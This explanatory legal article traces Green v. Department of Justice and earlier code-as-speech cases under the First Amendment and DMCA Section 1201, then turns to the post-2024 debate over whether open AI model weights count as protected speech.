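# Green v. Department of Justice and whether AI code and model weights are protected speech

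## Code as speech, the ban on breaking digital locks, and the lawsuit of 2016

*Green v. Department of Justice* is a First Amendment challenge to Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that bans breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works and dealing in tools for breaking them. In July 2016, Matthew Green, a computer security researcher, and Andrew "bunnie" Huang, an electrical engineer, asked a federal court in Washington, D.C. to strike the section down. Both wanted to publish working code and argued that code is speech. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against them in 2022 and 2024, reasoning that government may regulate code for what it does. People cite the case in arguments about AI because publishing a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine what the model outputs) also means publishing something that a computer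 runs.

### The questions a court asks

The First Amendment forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech, but courts uphold many laws that restrict speech. Tatel (2022), in *Green v. United States Department of Justice*, sets out the steps for assessing a First Amendment challenge. Courts first decide whether the activity is speech that the Amendment protects. If it is, they ask whether the law is content-based, meaning that it applies because of the topic or message expressed, or content-neutral, meaning that it does not. The answer determines which test the law must pass.

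A content-based law faces strict scrutiny, under which the government must prove that the law furthers a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, a milder test. As the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained in its June 2019 opinion in *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice*, such a law must serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and it must not burden substantially more speech than that interest requires. Congress need not choose the least restrictive means, as long as the interest would be served less effectively without the law. The government still carries the burden of proof, and under the Supreme Court's 1994 *Turner Broadcasting* decision it must show that the harms are real rather than conjectural.

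Some acts are part speech and part something else. The standard example is David O'Brien's burning of his draft card to protest the Vietnam War. In 1968 the Supreme Court held in his case that a sufficiently important interest in regulating the non-speech element of such an act can justify incidental limits on the speech. Much of the argument over code is about whether publishing a program resembles burning a draft card.

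A plaintiff also has to choose how much of a law to attack. In an as-applied challenge, she argues that the law is unconstitutional when enforced against her own conduct. In a facial challenge, she argues that the law is invalid as written. Courts dislike facial challenges but are more willing to allow them in speech cases. One ground is overbreadth, meaning that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial relative to its lawful ones. Overbreadth lets a plaintiff assert the rights of people outside the case, on the theory that the threat of prosecution silences people who will never go to court. The Supreme Court has called the doctrine "strong medicine" and said that judges should use it sparingly.

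Another ground for a facial challenge is prior restraint, a rule that requires official permission before a person may speak or publish. Courts presume such rules unconstitutional. Under *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, a licensing scheme must provide a decision within a short fixed time and quick review by a judge, and it must require the censor to go to court and prove the case for suppression. A scheme can also fail because it lets officials refuse permission for any reason, even if they never abuse that freedom, since applicants who fear a refusal will censor themselves.

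### Three cases about code

As a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method he called Snuffle. He set it out in a paper, in English instructions and in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish, officials told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to export it. Bernstein sued in February 1995. In April 1996 the trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, treated source code as speech under the First Amendment. This was the first such ruling, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* case history.

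By the time the dispute reached the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, the Commerce Department ran the licensing of encryption exports. Posting encryption code on the internet counted as an export because foreigners could download it. Officials judged each application by whether the export was consistent with national security and foreign policy interests, and the rules did not narrow that standard. They had 90 days to decide, unless they referred the application to the President, who had no deadline. No court could review the final decision. The rules exempted the same code on paper, but the government reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan.

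In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel struck down the scheme by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. Fletcher (1999), writing for the majority, found that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations, to express ideas more precisely than prose can. The government had argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine without informing anybody. Fletcher replied that a computer cannot run source code until a compiler program translates it into object code, the machine-readable form. She added that even a small amount of "direct functionality" does not remove the protection that expression otherwise has. She noted in a footnote that if it did, the Supreme Court would have begun O'Brien's case by asking whether burning his draft card kept him warm.

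The holding was much narrower than its reputation. Fletcher expressed no opinion on object code, since Snuffle did not involve any and the record held no evidence that cryptographers used it expressively. She wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and she did not decide whether the export rules were content-based. The rules failed because they combined a licence requirement that applied directly to scientific expression with boundless official discretion and inadequate safeguards. The facts also favoured Bernstein, because his Snuffle code left out an essential component and could not encrypt anything as it stood.

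Judge T.G. Nelson, dissenting, thought the majority had treated an uncommon use of encryption code as the typical one. He agreed that academics exchange such code to discuss it, but said most people who obtain it want to keep their messages secret and have no interest in reading the code. He therefore considered exporting source code closer to conduct than to speech, and thought Bernstein should have argued that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work.

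The courts never settled that disagreement. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* before a larger bench and withdrew the panel's opinion (Hug, 1999). Before the rehearing, the government loosened its rules on open source encryption software. The appeals court sent the case back in April 2000, and in 2003 Patel ruled that Bernstein no longer had standing, the personal stake a plaintiff needs to sue. Lawyers still cite Fletcher's reasoning, but courts don't have to follow the withdrawn opinion.

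The precedent that survived the encryption fights came from Ohio. Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department told him he could freely export a printed chapter of his textbook but would need a licence for an electronic copy if it contained the controlled code. A trial judge sided with the government, finding that what source code does overshadows what it expresses. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and neighbouring states, reversed that decision. The opinion by Martin (2000) in *Junger v. Daley* holds that the First Amendment protects source code because it is a means of exchanging information and ideas about programming. Martin compared code to a musical score, which few people can read but musicians still use to communicate.

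Martin held that courts should consider the code's function later in the analysis, when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating, and he accepted that national security can outweigh an interest in speech. The record did not show whether it did in this case. Since the Commerce Department had just rewritten its rules, the Sixth Circuit sent the case back without deciding whether they were constitutional. *Junger* therefore establishes that the First Amendment covers source code, but it gives little guidance on when the government may regulate that code.

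*Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the case that shaped *Green*, concerned DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption from DVDs. Film studios sued Eric Corley and his company, 2600 Enterprises, for posting it online, relying on the DMCA's ban on supplying such tools. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, agreed with Corley that code is speech, holding that instructions a human being can understand qualify even if their author meant a computer to execute them. But it upheld an injunction that barred the defendants from posting DeCSS and from knowingly linking to sites that carried it.

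The court treated DeCSS as speech insofar as it conveyed information to a programmer, but not insofar as it instructed a computer to decrypt a disc. Because Congress had aimed the ban only at the second function, the court found the law content-neutral and any burden on speech incidental, and it applied intermediate scrutiny. It held that preventing piracy was a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas. Corley's side also argued that the ban prevented lawful use of film clips, but the court found the evidence for this scanty.

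*Corley* and the encryption cases conflict less than their results suggest. Bernstein and Junger needed permission from officials, whereas Corley faced a flat ban that Congress wrote and courts enforced. The main difference is the stage at which the courts considered what code does. Martin weighed the code's function among the government's reasons for regulating. The Second Circuit considered it earlier, when deciding that the law was content-neutral, and so did not apply strict scrutiny. The obvious objection is that nobody can publish a program for others to read without also publishing something that works, so an order to take down DeCSS keeps it from curious programmers as well as pirates. The Second Circuit answered that the Constitution allows incidental losses of that kind when the interest behind the law is strong enough.

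### How Section 1201 works

Congress passed the DMCA in 1998 to carry out two international copyright treaties and reassure copyright owners, who feared that perfect digital copies of their works would spread worldwide instantly. Copyright law already punished illegal copying. Section 1201 of the DMCA added a ban on breaking the digital locks that protect copyrighted works.

The anti-circumvention provision, Section 1201(a)(1), forbids bypassing a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. A lock counts if, in its normal operation, a person needs information or a process authorised by the copyright owner to access the work. Tatel's examples are the password on a Netflix account and the code that stops a reader from copying an electronic book into another format. Circumvention covers descrambling, decrypting, removing, disabling or otherwise bypassing the lock without the owner's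 authority.

The anti-trafficking provision, Section 1201(a)(2), deals with tools. It forbids anyone to make, import, offer to the public, provide or otherwise traffic in a technology, product, service or component that meets any one of these tests:

- its maker designed or produced it primarily to circumvent an access lock;
- it has only limited commercially significant purpose or use apart from circumvention;
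- its seller, or someone working with the seller, markets it for use in circumvention.

A sister provision, Section 1201(b), covers tools that defeat locks on copying as opposed to access. Green and Huang did not challenge it.

A person injured by a violation can sue. Prosecutors can bring charges if the violation was wilful and for financial gain, and a first offence carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $500,000. Courts disagree on whether the government or a private plaintiff must also show a link to copyright infringement. The Federal Circuit required one in *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), but the Second Circuit in *Corley* and the Ninth Circuit in a later case did not.

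That division matters because of fair use, the copyright defence that permits some unlicensed uses, such as criticism, teaching and research. The Supreme Court has described fair use as one of copyright law's built-in accommodations to free speech. Under the *Corley* reading, a teacher who decrypts a disc to show a class thirty seconds of film may violate Section 1201 without infringing copyright.

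The statute's permanent exemption for law enforcement applies to both provisions, while the one for libraries deciding whether to buy a work excuses only the act of circumvention. Other permanent exemptions cover security testing, reverse engineering and encryption research. The statute also provides for temporary exemptions through a rulemaking held every three years. The Librarian of Congress, advised by the Register of Copyrights, decides whether the ban is hurting people who want to make non-infringing uses of particular classes of works and, if so, exempts those uses for the next three years. The factors the Librarian must consider include the effect on teaching, research and criticism, the effect on the market for the works, and any others the Librarian thinks appropriate.

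These three-year exemptions apply only to the anti-circumvention provision. In 2015, for example, the Librarian allowed people to unlock works to convert them for visually impaired readers, but had no power to let anyone sell those readers the unlocking software.

Early enforcement gave researchers reason for caution. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* recounts two episodes that critics of the law often cited. Edward Felten, a professor who had decrypted software protecting digital music, was threatened with liability if he presented his findings. Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, faced criminal charges under the anti-trafficking provision. Neither episode led to a definitive court ruling on what the law meant.

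### A book, a video recorder and seven counts

Green teaches computer science at Johns Hopkins University and looks for flaws in systems that people rely on. By 2016 he and his team had found weaknesses in the anti-theft systems of millions of cars and in the encryption behind nearly a third of the world's websites. The Librarian had granted an exemption for security research in 2015, but it mainly covered consumer devices, cars and certain medical implants. Green also wanted to examine toll collection systems, industrial firewalls and the devices that protect the cryptographic keys for credit card payments. He was also writing an academic book on the methods of security research, with instructions in English and examples of code that could bypass security measures. Because he expected to earn royalties from the book, he risked criminal penalties.

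Huang's project was a box called NeTVCR. Most televisions receive high-definition video through an HDMI cable. High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which Intel developed, encrypts the signal so that only licensed devices can display it. Huang's earlier product, NeTV, could lay text or graphics over the picture without decrypting the signal. NeTVCR would decrypt it so that the owner could record a programme, move it to another device, or put a presidential debate and a commentator's live blog on the same screen. Huang and his company, Alphamax, meant to sell the device and publish its code so that others could improve it.

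The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, represented the plaintiffs, and its *Green v. Department of Justice* page describes a "legal cloud" hanging over Green's research. Green, Huang and Alphamax (2016) filed their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* on 21 July 2016 without waiting to be prosecuted. It brought seven counts against the Justice Department and the officials who ran the triennial rulemaking.

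The first two counts challenged the law on its face. One alleged that Section 1201 is overbroad because it restricts a large amount of fair use and other lawful expression. The other called the triennial rulemaking a prior restraint, because people who wanted to use locked works in their own speech had to get a government official's permission first and could wait up to three years for the chance to ask. They also had to prove their own case, with no guarantee that a judge would review a refusal. The officials had even cited automobile pollution and energy policy as reasons to narrow or deny exemptions. Three more counts claimed the law was unconstitutional as applied to Green, Huang and Alphamax. The last two challenged the Librarian's 2015 refusals under the First Amendment and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules.

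### The district court, 2019 and 2021

Judge Emmet Sullivan took almost three years to rule on the government's motion to dismiss, issuing his decision on 27 June 2019. He held that the plaintiffs could sue without first risking arrest, because the government had prosecuted people under Section 1201 before and had not ruled out prosecuting these plaintiffs. He also agreed that using and sharing code implicates the First Amendment, but he dismissed both facial claims.

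The overbreadth claim failed because it duplicated the as-applied claims. Overbreadth doctrine protects third parties whom a law would harm differently from the plaintiffs, but these plaintiffs had alleged the same injury to fair use for others as for themselves. On prior restraint, Sullivan found no allegation that the Librarian had refused exemptions because of what applicants wanted to say or who they were. In *Bernstein*, by contrast, Fletcher's panel had treated unlimited discretion as a defect in itself, however officials used it, and the Librarian's power to consider any "appropriate" factor looks fairly unlimited. Sullivan reasoned that the Librarian judges classes of works and types of use under copyright law, rather than reading a film or a newspaper and deciding whether the public may see it.

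The challenges to the 2015 refusals failed on more technical grounds. The Library of Congress is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act, and the plaintiffs had not answered the government's argument that the refusals complied with the First Amendment.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia let the as-applied claims go forward. It adopted *Corley*'s division of code into speech and function, classed Section 1201 as content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny. The government asserted that publishing decryption code would weaken access controls and discourage copyright owners from putting their work online, but it had put no facts in the record to support this, and at that stage the judge had to accept the plaintiffs' version of events.

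The plaintiffs next asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped the government from enforcing the law against them while the case continued. To get one, they had to show, among other things, that they were likely to win. Sullivan refused on 15 July 2021, and his reasons were very different for each of the two men.

Green lost because the law probably did not forbid his book. He had obtained a broader research exemption in 2018 and now sought protection only for publishing. *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2021), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, applies the three tests for a forbidden tool and finds that the book meets none of them. Its main purpose was scholarly, and Green planned to advertise it as a way to learn security research. The government had earlier warned in a motion that if Green published decryption code, nobody could guarantee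 that readers would use it only for research. By October 2019, however, its lawyers were arguing that academic publications do not typically count as trafficking. Green therefore received an assurance about this one book, but the court did not rule on whether the Constitution protected its publication.

Huang's device was plainly a circumvention tool, so his claim reached the constitutional question. Sullivan called the government's argument that code inside such a device is not speech "compelling", but did not rule on it. He assumed that the First Amendment applied and found that the law survived intermediate scrutiny, because this time the government had brought evidence. In his failed request for an exemption in the 2018 rulemaking, Huang had not disputed that NeTVCR could let people record almost anything a television can show and put it online. The president of the company that licenses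 HDCP declared that such products would "eviscerate" virtually every system for protecting video. The Copyright Office had listed alternatives, such as existing recorders or a second screen, and found that Huang had not explained why they were inadequate.

That evidence came largely from people with a stake in HDCP, including the other main witness, a senior engineer at Intel. The complaint also casts some doubt on it, because it notes that someone posted HDCP's master key on the internet in 2010, so the means of defeating the system had been public for more than a decade. The government could reply that the legal ban kept unlicensed recorders out of the shops, and that a court applying intermediate scrutiny asks only whether the government's interest would fare worse without the law.

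The plaintiffs had argued that Judge Sullivan could avoid the constitutional issue by reading the statute to automatically give anyone making a non-infringing use the copyright owner's authority to break the lock. He rejected that reading, as other courts had, because it would undo the scheme Congress wrote. Green and Huang appealed the denial of the injunction and tried to include their dismissed facial claims in the appeal.

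## The appeals court rulings of 2022 and 2024

Judge David Tatel wrote the opinion for a unanimous three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, on 6 December 2022. The panel was reviewing only Sullivan's refusal of a preliminary injunction, so it had to decide whether Green and Huang were likely to win and could leave a final ruling on the law for later.

### The ruling of 2022

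Green and Huang also asked the panel to revive the two facial claims that Sullivan dismissed in 2019. A party can normally appeal only when the trial court has finished the whole case, and the as-applied claims were still pending. The plaintiffs argued that the dismissed claims were too closely tied to the injunction to be separated from it. Tatel disagreed because each man could win the right to pursue his own project without proving the law invalid for everyone.

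Green's request failed for lack of standing because he had to show a credible threat of prosecution. *Green v. United States Department of Justice* records that the court asked at oral argument whether Green could legally publish his book even if it held enough code for someone to piece together a circumvention tool. The government's lawyer said yes, which removed the threat.

That answer gives other authors only limited assurance. In the next appeal, EFF (2023) complained that the Justice Department had never put the answer in writing or promised that future Attorneys General would honour it. Boynton, Tenny and Springer (2024) then repeated it in writing for the department in *Brief for Appellees*. They said the anti-trafficking provision would not stop Green from publishing, because it covers only things that someone designs, produces or markets for circumvention, or that have little other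 commercial use. McSherry, Walsh and colleagues (2024) replied in *Appellants' Reply Brief* that the government had still addressed only Green's own book, not every publication that explains how to defeat a lock.

The D.C. Circuit took Huang's claim through all three steps of a First Amendment case, starting with whether his code is speech. Tatel wrote that the panel had "no need to address that question", although reports of the case often say it held that the code is speech. The government had not disputed the point in its brief, and at argument its lawyer conceded that code is expressive if someone writes it for another person to read. Tatel added that every other federal appeals court to consider the issue agreed, and cited *Corley* and *Junger*. The concession settles the point only for this case, so the government can still argue the opposite in a later case in Washington. It also covered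 only code written for people to read, which leaves out object code.

At the second step, Tatel found Section 1201 content-neutral. He relied on *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising*, a Supreme Court decision from earlier in 2022. The city allowed signs advertising something at the same location but prohibited signs advertising something elsewhere. The advertisers argued that this rule was content-based because officials had to read a sign to know which kind it was. The Supreme Court rejected that argument because the words mattered only for determining whether the sign was at the same location as the thing it advertised.

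Tatel called the Austin decision "virtually dispositive". Someone enforcing Section 1201 must read a program to find out what it does, but the law applies regardless of any idea the program conveys to a reader. He thought Huang's case was easier than Austin's because the city had regulated signs as speech, whereas Congress had regulated code only for its function.

The comparison is imperfect because an advertiser in Austin could legally hang the same sign on the shop it advertised, while Huang could not make NeTVCR's code stop decrypting video without rewriting it. The government's concession about Green suggests a reply, though Tatel did not make it. If a textbook may contain working circumvention code and a video recorder may not, legality depends on the purpose for which someone supplies the code as well as on its text.

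Third, Tatel applied intermediate scrutiny, which he said the law "easily survives". Congress wanted copyright owners to feel safe putting their work online, and in 2017 the Register of Copyrights had studied Section 1201 and found its overall structure sound. Like Sullivan, the panel also accepted the industry evidence that NeTVCR would undermine the protection of almost all video.

Huang spent most of his brief arguing for strict scrutiny, and Tatel found that he had offered no meaningful response to the government's case under intermediate scrutiny. Tatel therefore barely discussed whether a narrower law would have protected video equally well. A better-prepared plaintiff could raise that question, although intermediate scrutiny does not require Congress to choose the least restrictive means.

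The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, summed up the ruling on the day it came out in the title of its post, *Computer Code Can Be Regulated Because of What It Does*. EFF called the ruling narrow, and procedurally it was, since it decided only that one man was unlikely to win. But Tatel's reasoning at the second step does not depend on copyright, and lawyers can use it to defend other laws that regulate programs for their function.

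### The change of course

The panel had left the plaintiffs with as-applied claims that were likely to fail and facial claims that they could not yet appeal. They dismissed the as-applied claims with prejudice, meaning that they cannot bring them again, to get a final judgment that would let them appeal Sullivan's 2019 dismissal of the facial claims. Sullivan entered that judgment on 9 May 2023.

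It also ended Green and Huang's request for permission to publish their own code. After nearly seven years, they were now asking the court to strike down Section 1201(a) for everyone, largely because of its effect on film-makers, teachers, readers and repairers who were not parties to the case. A different panel heard the case in May 2024, and Judge Pillard wrote its unanimous opinion, dated 2 August 2024.

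### The overbreadth claim

The plaintiffs based their argument on fair use. The Supreme Court has said that copyright laws need no further First Amendment scrutiny as long as Congress does not alter the traditional contours of copyright, such as fair use. EFF argued that Section 1201 alters those contours because it often bars people from unlocking films that they may lawfully quote. Section 1201 also forbids some acts that have nothing to do with copying. Copyright gives an author no right to stop a buyer from reading a program, but decrypting the program to read it can violate Section 1201.

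Pillard illustrated the problem in the 2024 opinion. She imagined a film-maker who is shooting a fictional drama about emergency responders to the September 11 attacks and wants to show their families watching real news footage on television. Fair use might protect her from a copyright infringement claim, but if she broke a digital lock to get the footage, she would still be liable under Section 1201 unless an exemption applied. When Green and Huang sued, the relevant exemption covered documentaries but not fiction. By 2021 the Librarian had extended it to fictional films that use a clip for its historical significance, so the exemption would probably cover her now.

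Pillard called it ironic that fair users, if they really had a First Amendment right to break locks, would have it with or without an exemption and could rely on it if sued. The exemptions would only give some of them certainty in advance. Exemptions might even deter less speech than fair use itself does, because a film-maker can look up an exemption, but it usually takes a trial to settle whether a use is fair.

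That is true for people whose use appears on the Librarian's list. Anyone else would have to break the lock, risk a lawsuit or prosecution, and hope that a judge recognised the constitutional right. Overbreadth doctrine exists because people in that position tend to keep quiet. Pillard, however, rejected the premise that the First Amendment protects every fair use, so she did not rest her decision on the irony.

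Her main reason was that Section 1201(a) regulates conduct. Neither decrypting a file nor selling the means to do it communicates a message. She adopted the government's comparison with lock picks: selling tools for breaking into bookshops is not expression merely because bookshops contain books. The Supreme Court has said that an overbreadth challenge will "rarely, if ever" succeed against a law that is not aimed at speech or at conduct necessarily associated with it, such as picketing.

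The plaintiffs also had to show that the law's unconstitutional applications were substantially disproportionate to its lawful ones. Pillard found many lawful applications. Prosecutors had used the law against people who sold counterfeit cards for watching satellite television and chips for playing pirated video games. The law also forbids hacking into a music service to listen for free, or removing the time limit from a rented film, and the plaintiffs did not claim a right to do either.

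She then added the repair of cars, medical devices and smart alarm clocks. The plaintiffs had cited the spread of locked software into ordinary objects as evidence that the law had outgrown its purpose, but Pillard counted it in the law's favor. Fixing an alarm clock is not expression, so a ban on unlocking its software does not violate the First Amendment, even when the unlocking has nothing to do with piracy. Under overbreadth doctrine, a law becomes harder to strike down the more non-expressive activity it forbids, which is an odd result.

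Pillard rejected the plaintiffs' examples of burdened speech for a different reason. In her view, the right to read does not include a right of access to everything a person wants to read, and fair use does not include a right to obtain a work in order to use it. Otherwise, a theatre critic could ignore a theatre's ban on cameras to get a photograph for a review. She also thought that if the public could unlock any work at will, soon nothing worth reading would be published electronically.

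McSherry and colleagues answered the bookshop comparison well by pointing out that many of the people they were defending already owned the book. They compared the ban to forbidding someone to read the Elvish passages in a copy of *The Lord of the Rings*. They said the anti-trafficking provision was more like a ban on selling Latin dictionaries, meant to keep lay people from reading the Latin Bible, than a ban on lock picks. One of their examples was Nikon, which encrypted colour data in photographs taken with its cameras. Photographers owned the copyright in their pictures but had to use Nikon's software to edit them fully.

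Pillard answered the ownership point mainly by quoting *Corley*, where the Second Circuit said that fair use does not guarantee copying by one's preferred technique or in the original format. That answer is reasonable for someone who can watch a film but wants a better copy. It fits the Nikon case less well, because the lock there kept the copyright owner from her own data. Still, a few strong examples were not enough, because the plaintiffs had to show a lopsided ratio of unconstitutional applications to constitutional ones. Nikon's customers could bring their own as-applied challenge.

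At oral argument the plaintiffs' lawyer gave the example of a fifth-grade teacher who wants to decrypt a DVD and extract a clip for a lesson. Pillard applied intermediate scrutiny and found that any burden was slight, since the teacher could play the disc in class and fast-forward to the scene. An existing exemption also covered him. The plaintiffs objected that someone had to ask the Librarian to renew it every three years. Pillard replied that an exemption benefits everyone in the class it describes, so many people can share the work of renewing it. She concluded that the plaintiffs had not plausibly identified any unconstitutional application.

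### The prior-restraint claim

The second facial claim was that the triennial rulemaking makes the Librarian a censor. EFF relied on *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), in which the Supreme Court struck down a city's permit scheme for newspaper racks on pavements. The mayor could attach any terms to a permit that he deemed "necessary and reasonable". EFF argued that the Librarian's power to consider any factor she thinks "appropriate" was nearly identical to the mayor's, and that a licensing law with such a clause is invalid even if no official ever abuses it.

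EFF also argued that the rulemaking lacks the safeguards required by *Freedman*, the film censorship case. Decisions can be slow even after a round begins. The round that opened in October 2008 did not end until July 2010. The plaintiffs also said the Librarian had favoured some speakers over others. The 2015 exemptions let university students, but not schoolchildren, extract film clips, and let museums, but not enthusiasts, preserve video games.

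Boynton and colleagues replied for the government that the rulemaking is not licensing, because nobody applies for personal permission and anyone whose use fits an exemption may rely on it without asking. They defended the different treatment of documentaries and fiction as ordinary fair use analysis. A documentary usually uses clips for criticism or comment, while a drama might use them as entertainment and undercut the market for licensed footage. The plaintiffs pointed out that exemptions can leave out people who do not take part in the rulemaking. In 2015, an exemption for educational courses left out some kinds of non-profit organisation that had not taken part.

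In *Green v. United States Department of Justice*, Pillard held that the claim failed at a threshold step, so the court did not decide whether the Librarian's standards are too vague or her decisions too slow. A plaintiff can challenge a licensing law on its face only if the law has a "close enough nexus to expression", or to activities that people usually engage in to express themselves, for censorship to be a serious danger. The danger is that speakers may trim what they say to please an official, or that an official with no clear standards may favour some views over others.

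The newspaper racks in *City of Lakewood* met this test because every newspaper rack distributes speech. But the Supreme Court said in the same case that laws requiring permits for buildings or soft drink machines were not open to this kind of challenge. An official might abuse a building permit law to stop an unpopular newspaper from putting up a new plant, but the paper would have to prove the abuse.

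Pillard grouped Section 1201 with building permit laws and compared it to trespass law. Trespass laws sometimes stop political protesters, but they also apply to drug dealers, footballers and bird watchers. Section 1201's ban on circumvention likewise applies to film-makers, repair technicians and pirates. She added that it leaves speakers other ways to make their point. A film-maker can buy a licence for a news clip, record the screen, re-enact the scene with actors or describe the event differently.

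The comparison to trespass law fits the ban better than the exemptions. Every three years, the Librarian decides which uses to exempt and must consider the effect on criticism, news reporting and teaching, so the Librarian sorts uses partly by their expressive purpose. Trespass law has no similar process. Pillard answered that the exemptions also cover activities such as repairing a hospital scanner, and that anyone who suspects discrimination can challenge the particular decision.

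She also set out the rules for licensing schemes that do reach expression. They differ according to what the official has to approve:

- If people need an official's approval of the content of their speech, the scheme must provide the strict procedural safeguards that *Freedman* requires, including prompt court review with the burden on the censor.
- If the scheme is content-neutral, it does not need those procedures. It must still contain standards adequate to guide the official's decision and allow a court to review it effectively.

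Pillard did not need to apply either rule. She also did not consider a scheme that requires a licence to publish code, since the triennial exemptions excuse only the act of breaking a digital lock. The second *Green* ruling therefore leaves open whether the First Amendment allows a licensing scheme like the one in *Bernstein*, where officials decided whether a cryptographer could post his program.

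### What the court left open, and the 2024 rulemaking

Other plaintiffs can still make several arguments. Pillard accepted that Section 1201(a) might burden someone's speech enough to fail intermediate scrutiny in a particular case. She also said a future plaintiff might plausibly argue that an exemption discriminates by content or viewpoint, which would bring in strict scrutiny. An obvious candidate is the split between documentary and fictional films, which Green and Huang had mentioned in their brief but had not used to argue for strict scrutiny.

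The panel also took no position on *Chamberlain*, the Federal Circuit decision that requires a link between circumvention and copyright infringement, because the plaintiffs had not asked it to read the statute that way. If the D.C. Circuit adopted that reading, many fair users would no longer need a constitutional defence.

Sullivan had dismissed the challenge to the 2015 refusals partly because he believed the Administrative Procedure Act did not cover the rulemaking. Earlier in 2024, while the appeal was pending, the D.C. Circuit rejected that view in *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress*. Applicants the Librarian turns down can now ask a court to review the decision under the Act, which weakens the plaintiffs' complaint that they had virtually no recourse.

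Green and Huang do not appear to have asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing or the Supreme Court for review. The Librarian completed the next triennial rulemaking in October 2024 and, with no opposition, renewed the exemption for good-faith security research.

She refused a new exemption for research on the trustworthiness of generative AI. According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024), the applicants wanted to study harmful outputs, such as biased or sexually explicit material, and said that Section 1201 stopped them from getting around safeguards such as account logins. Opponents called the proposal overbroad and premature. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department agency that advises on exemptions, supported a version of it. It thought that Section 1201 did not apply to most of the planned research, but that certain prompts might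 count as circumvention.

The Register of Copyrights advised against the exemption, and the Librarian followed her advice. The Register agreed that the research was important but found that the companies controlling the online platforms had created the obstacles, which an exemption from Section 1201 would not remove. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office as saying that the research was outside the scope of the section and that the refusal was not a judgement on its merits. Her explanation may reassure researchers, but they still lack the legal protection an exemption would have given them if a court later agreed with the Commerce Department agency about prompts.

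## The dispute since 2024 over whether model weights are speech

People wrote the code at issue in *Green*. A developer that releases an AI model usually publishes research papers and source code that people wrote, but it may also publish the model's weights, which nobody wrote. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. The papers are plainly speech, and under *Junger* and *Corley* the First Amendment also covers source code. Since 2024, lawyers have argued over whether it covers the weights as well.

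### What a release contains

Suppose someone wants to predict the monthly rent of a flat from its size. In the programming language Python, the program might look like this:

```python
def predict_rent(square_metres, weights):
    base, per_metre = weights
    return base + per_metre * square_metres
```

Even a reader who has never programmed can more or less follow this program. It needs two weights before it can predict a rent, and a separate training program finds them by adjusting both numbers until the predictions fit a list of real rents. If the weights are 300 and 12, the predicted rent for a flat of 50 square metres is $900. A person can interpret these weights too, since they mean that rent starts at $300 and rises by $12 for each square metre.

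A large language model is split between readable code and numerical weights in the same way, but it has billions of weights. Reading eight billion weights aloud at one per second would take about 250 years, and a listener would learn nothing, because the weights produce a meaningful answer only in combination.

The small model's two numbers describe the rental market and also control what the program does, so calling weights "data" or "instructions" does little to settle whether they are speech.

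### The letter of March 2024 and Rozenshtein's answer

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for public comments on open-weight models. The Commerce Department was also reportedly considering export controls on AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, and Mozilla led a reply signed by 23 organisations, including EFF, and 24 academics.

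*Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024) is mostly about policy. It asks officials to measure the extra risk of open models against closed ones and existing tools, and to prefer narrow remedies. It raises the constitutional point only in one clause and a footnote, warning that courts "may find" that export controls on publishing weights restrict scientific speech without enough justification. It cites *Junger* and the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion but not *Corley* or *Green*, in which the people who wanted to distribute code lost. It also doesn't explain why decisions about source code should apply to weights. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), submitted to the same consultation, argues more flatly that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models.

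Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, answered the CDT letter ten days later in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). He began by arguing that *Bernstein* shows only that something can be speech even though it is code. In his view, whether a particular piece of code is speech and whether a law regulates what the code expresses or what it does are separate questions.

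Rozenshtein then attacked the reasoning of *Junger*, which protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. Orin Kerr, another law professor, had objected in 2000 that everything conveys information about itself. For example, the best way to explain a new padlock is to let someone take it apart, and robbing a bank is a very instructive way to teach bank robbery. If conveying information in this way were enough to make something speech, the line between speech and conduct would disappear. Rozenshtein concluded that code counts as speech only when people use it much as they use language, mathematics or musical notation, and when its expressive role outweighs its functional one.

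Rozenshtein thought weights fell well short of that. People distribute them so that a computer can perform inference, calculating an output from an input. They do not normally use weights to communicate with each other, and even an expert cannot understand a trained model's numbers without running the model or analysing it by computer. He also considered whether weights might deserve protection as scientific data, since the raw output of a seismograph is equally hard to read, but argued that people mainly use weights to make a machine do something, not to describe the world.

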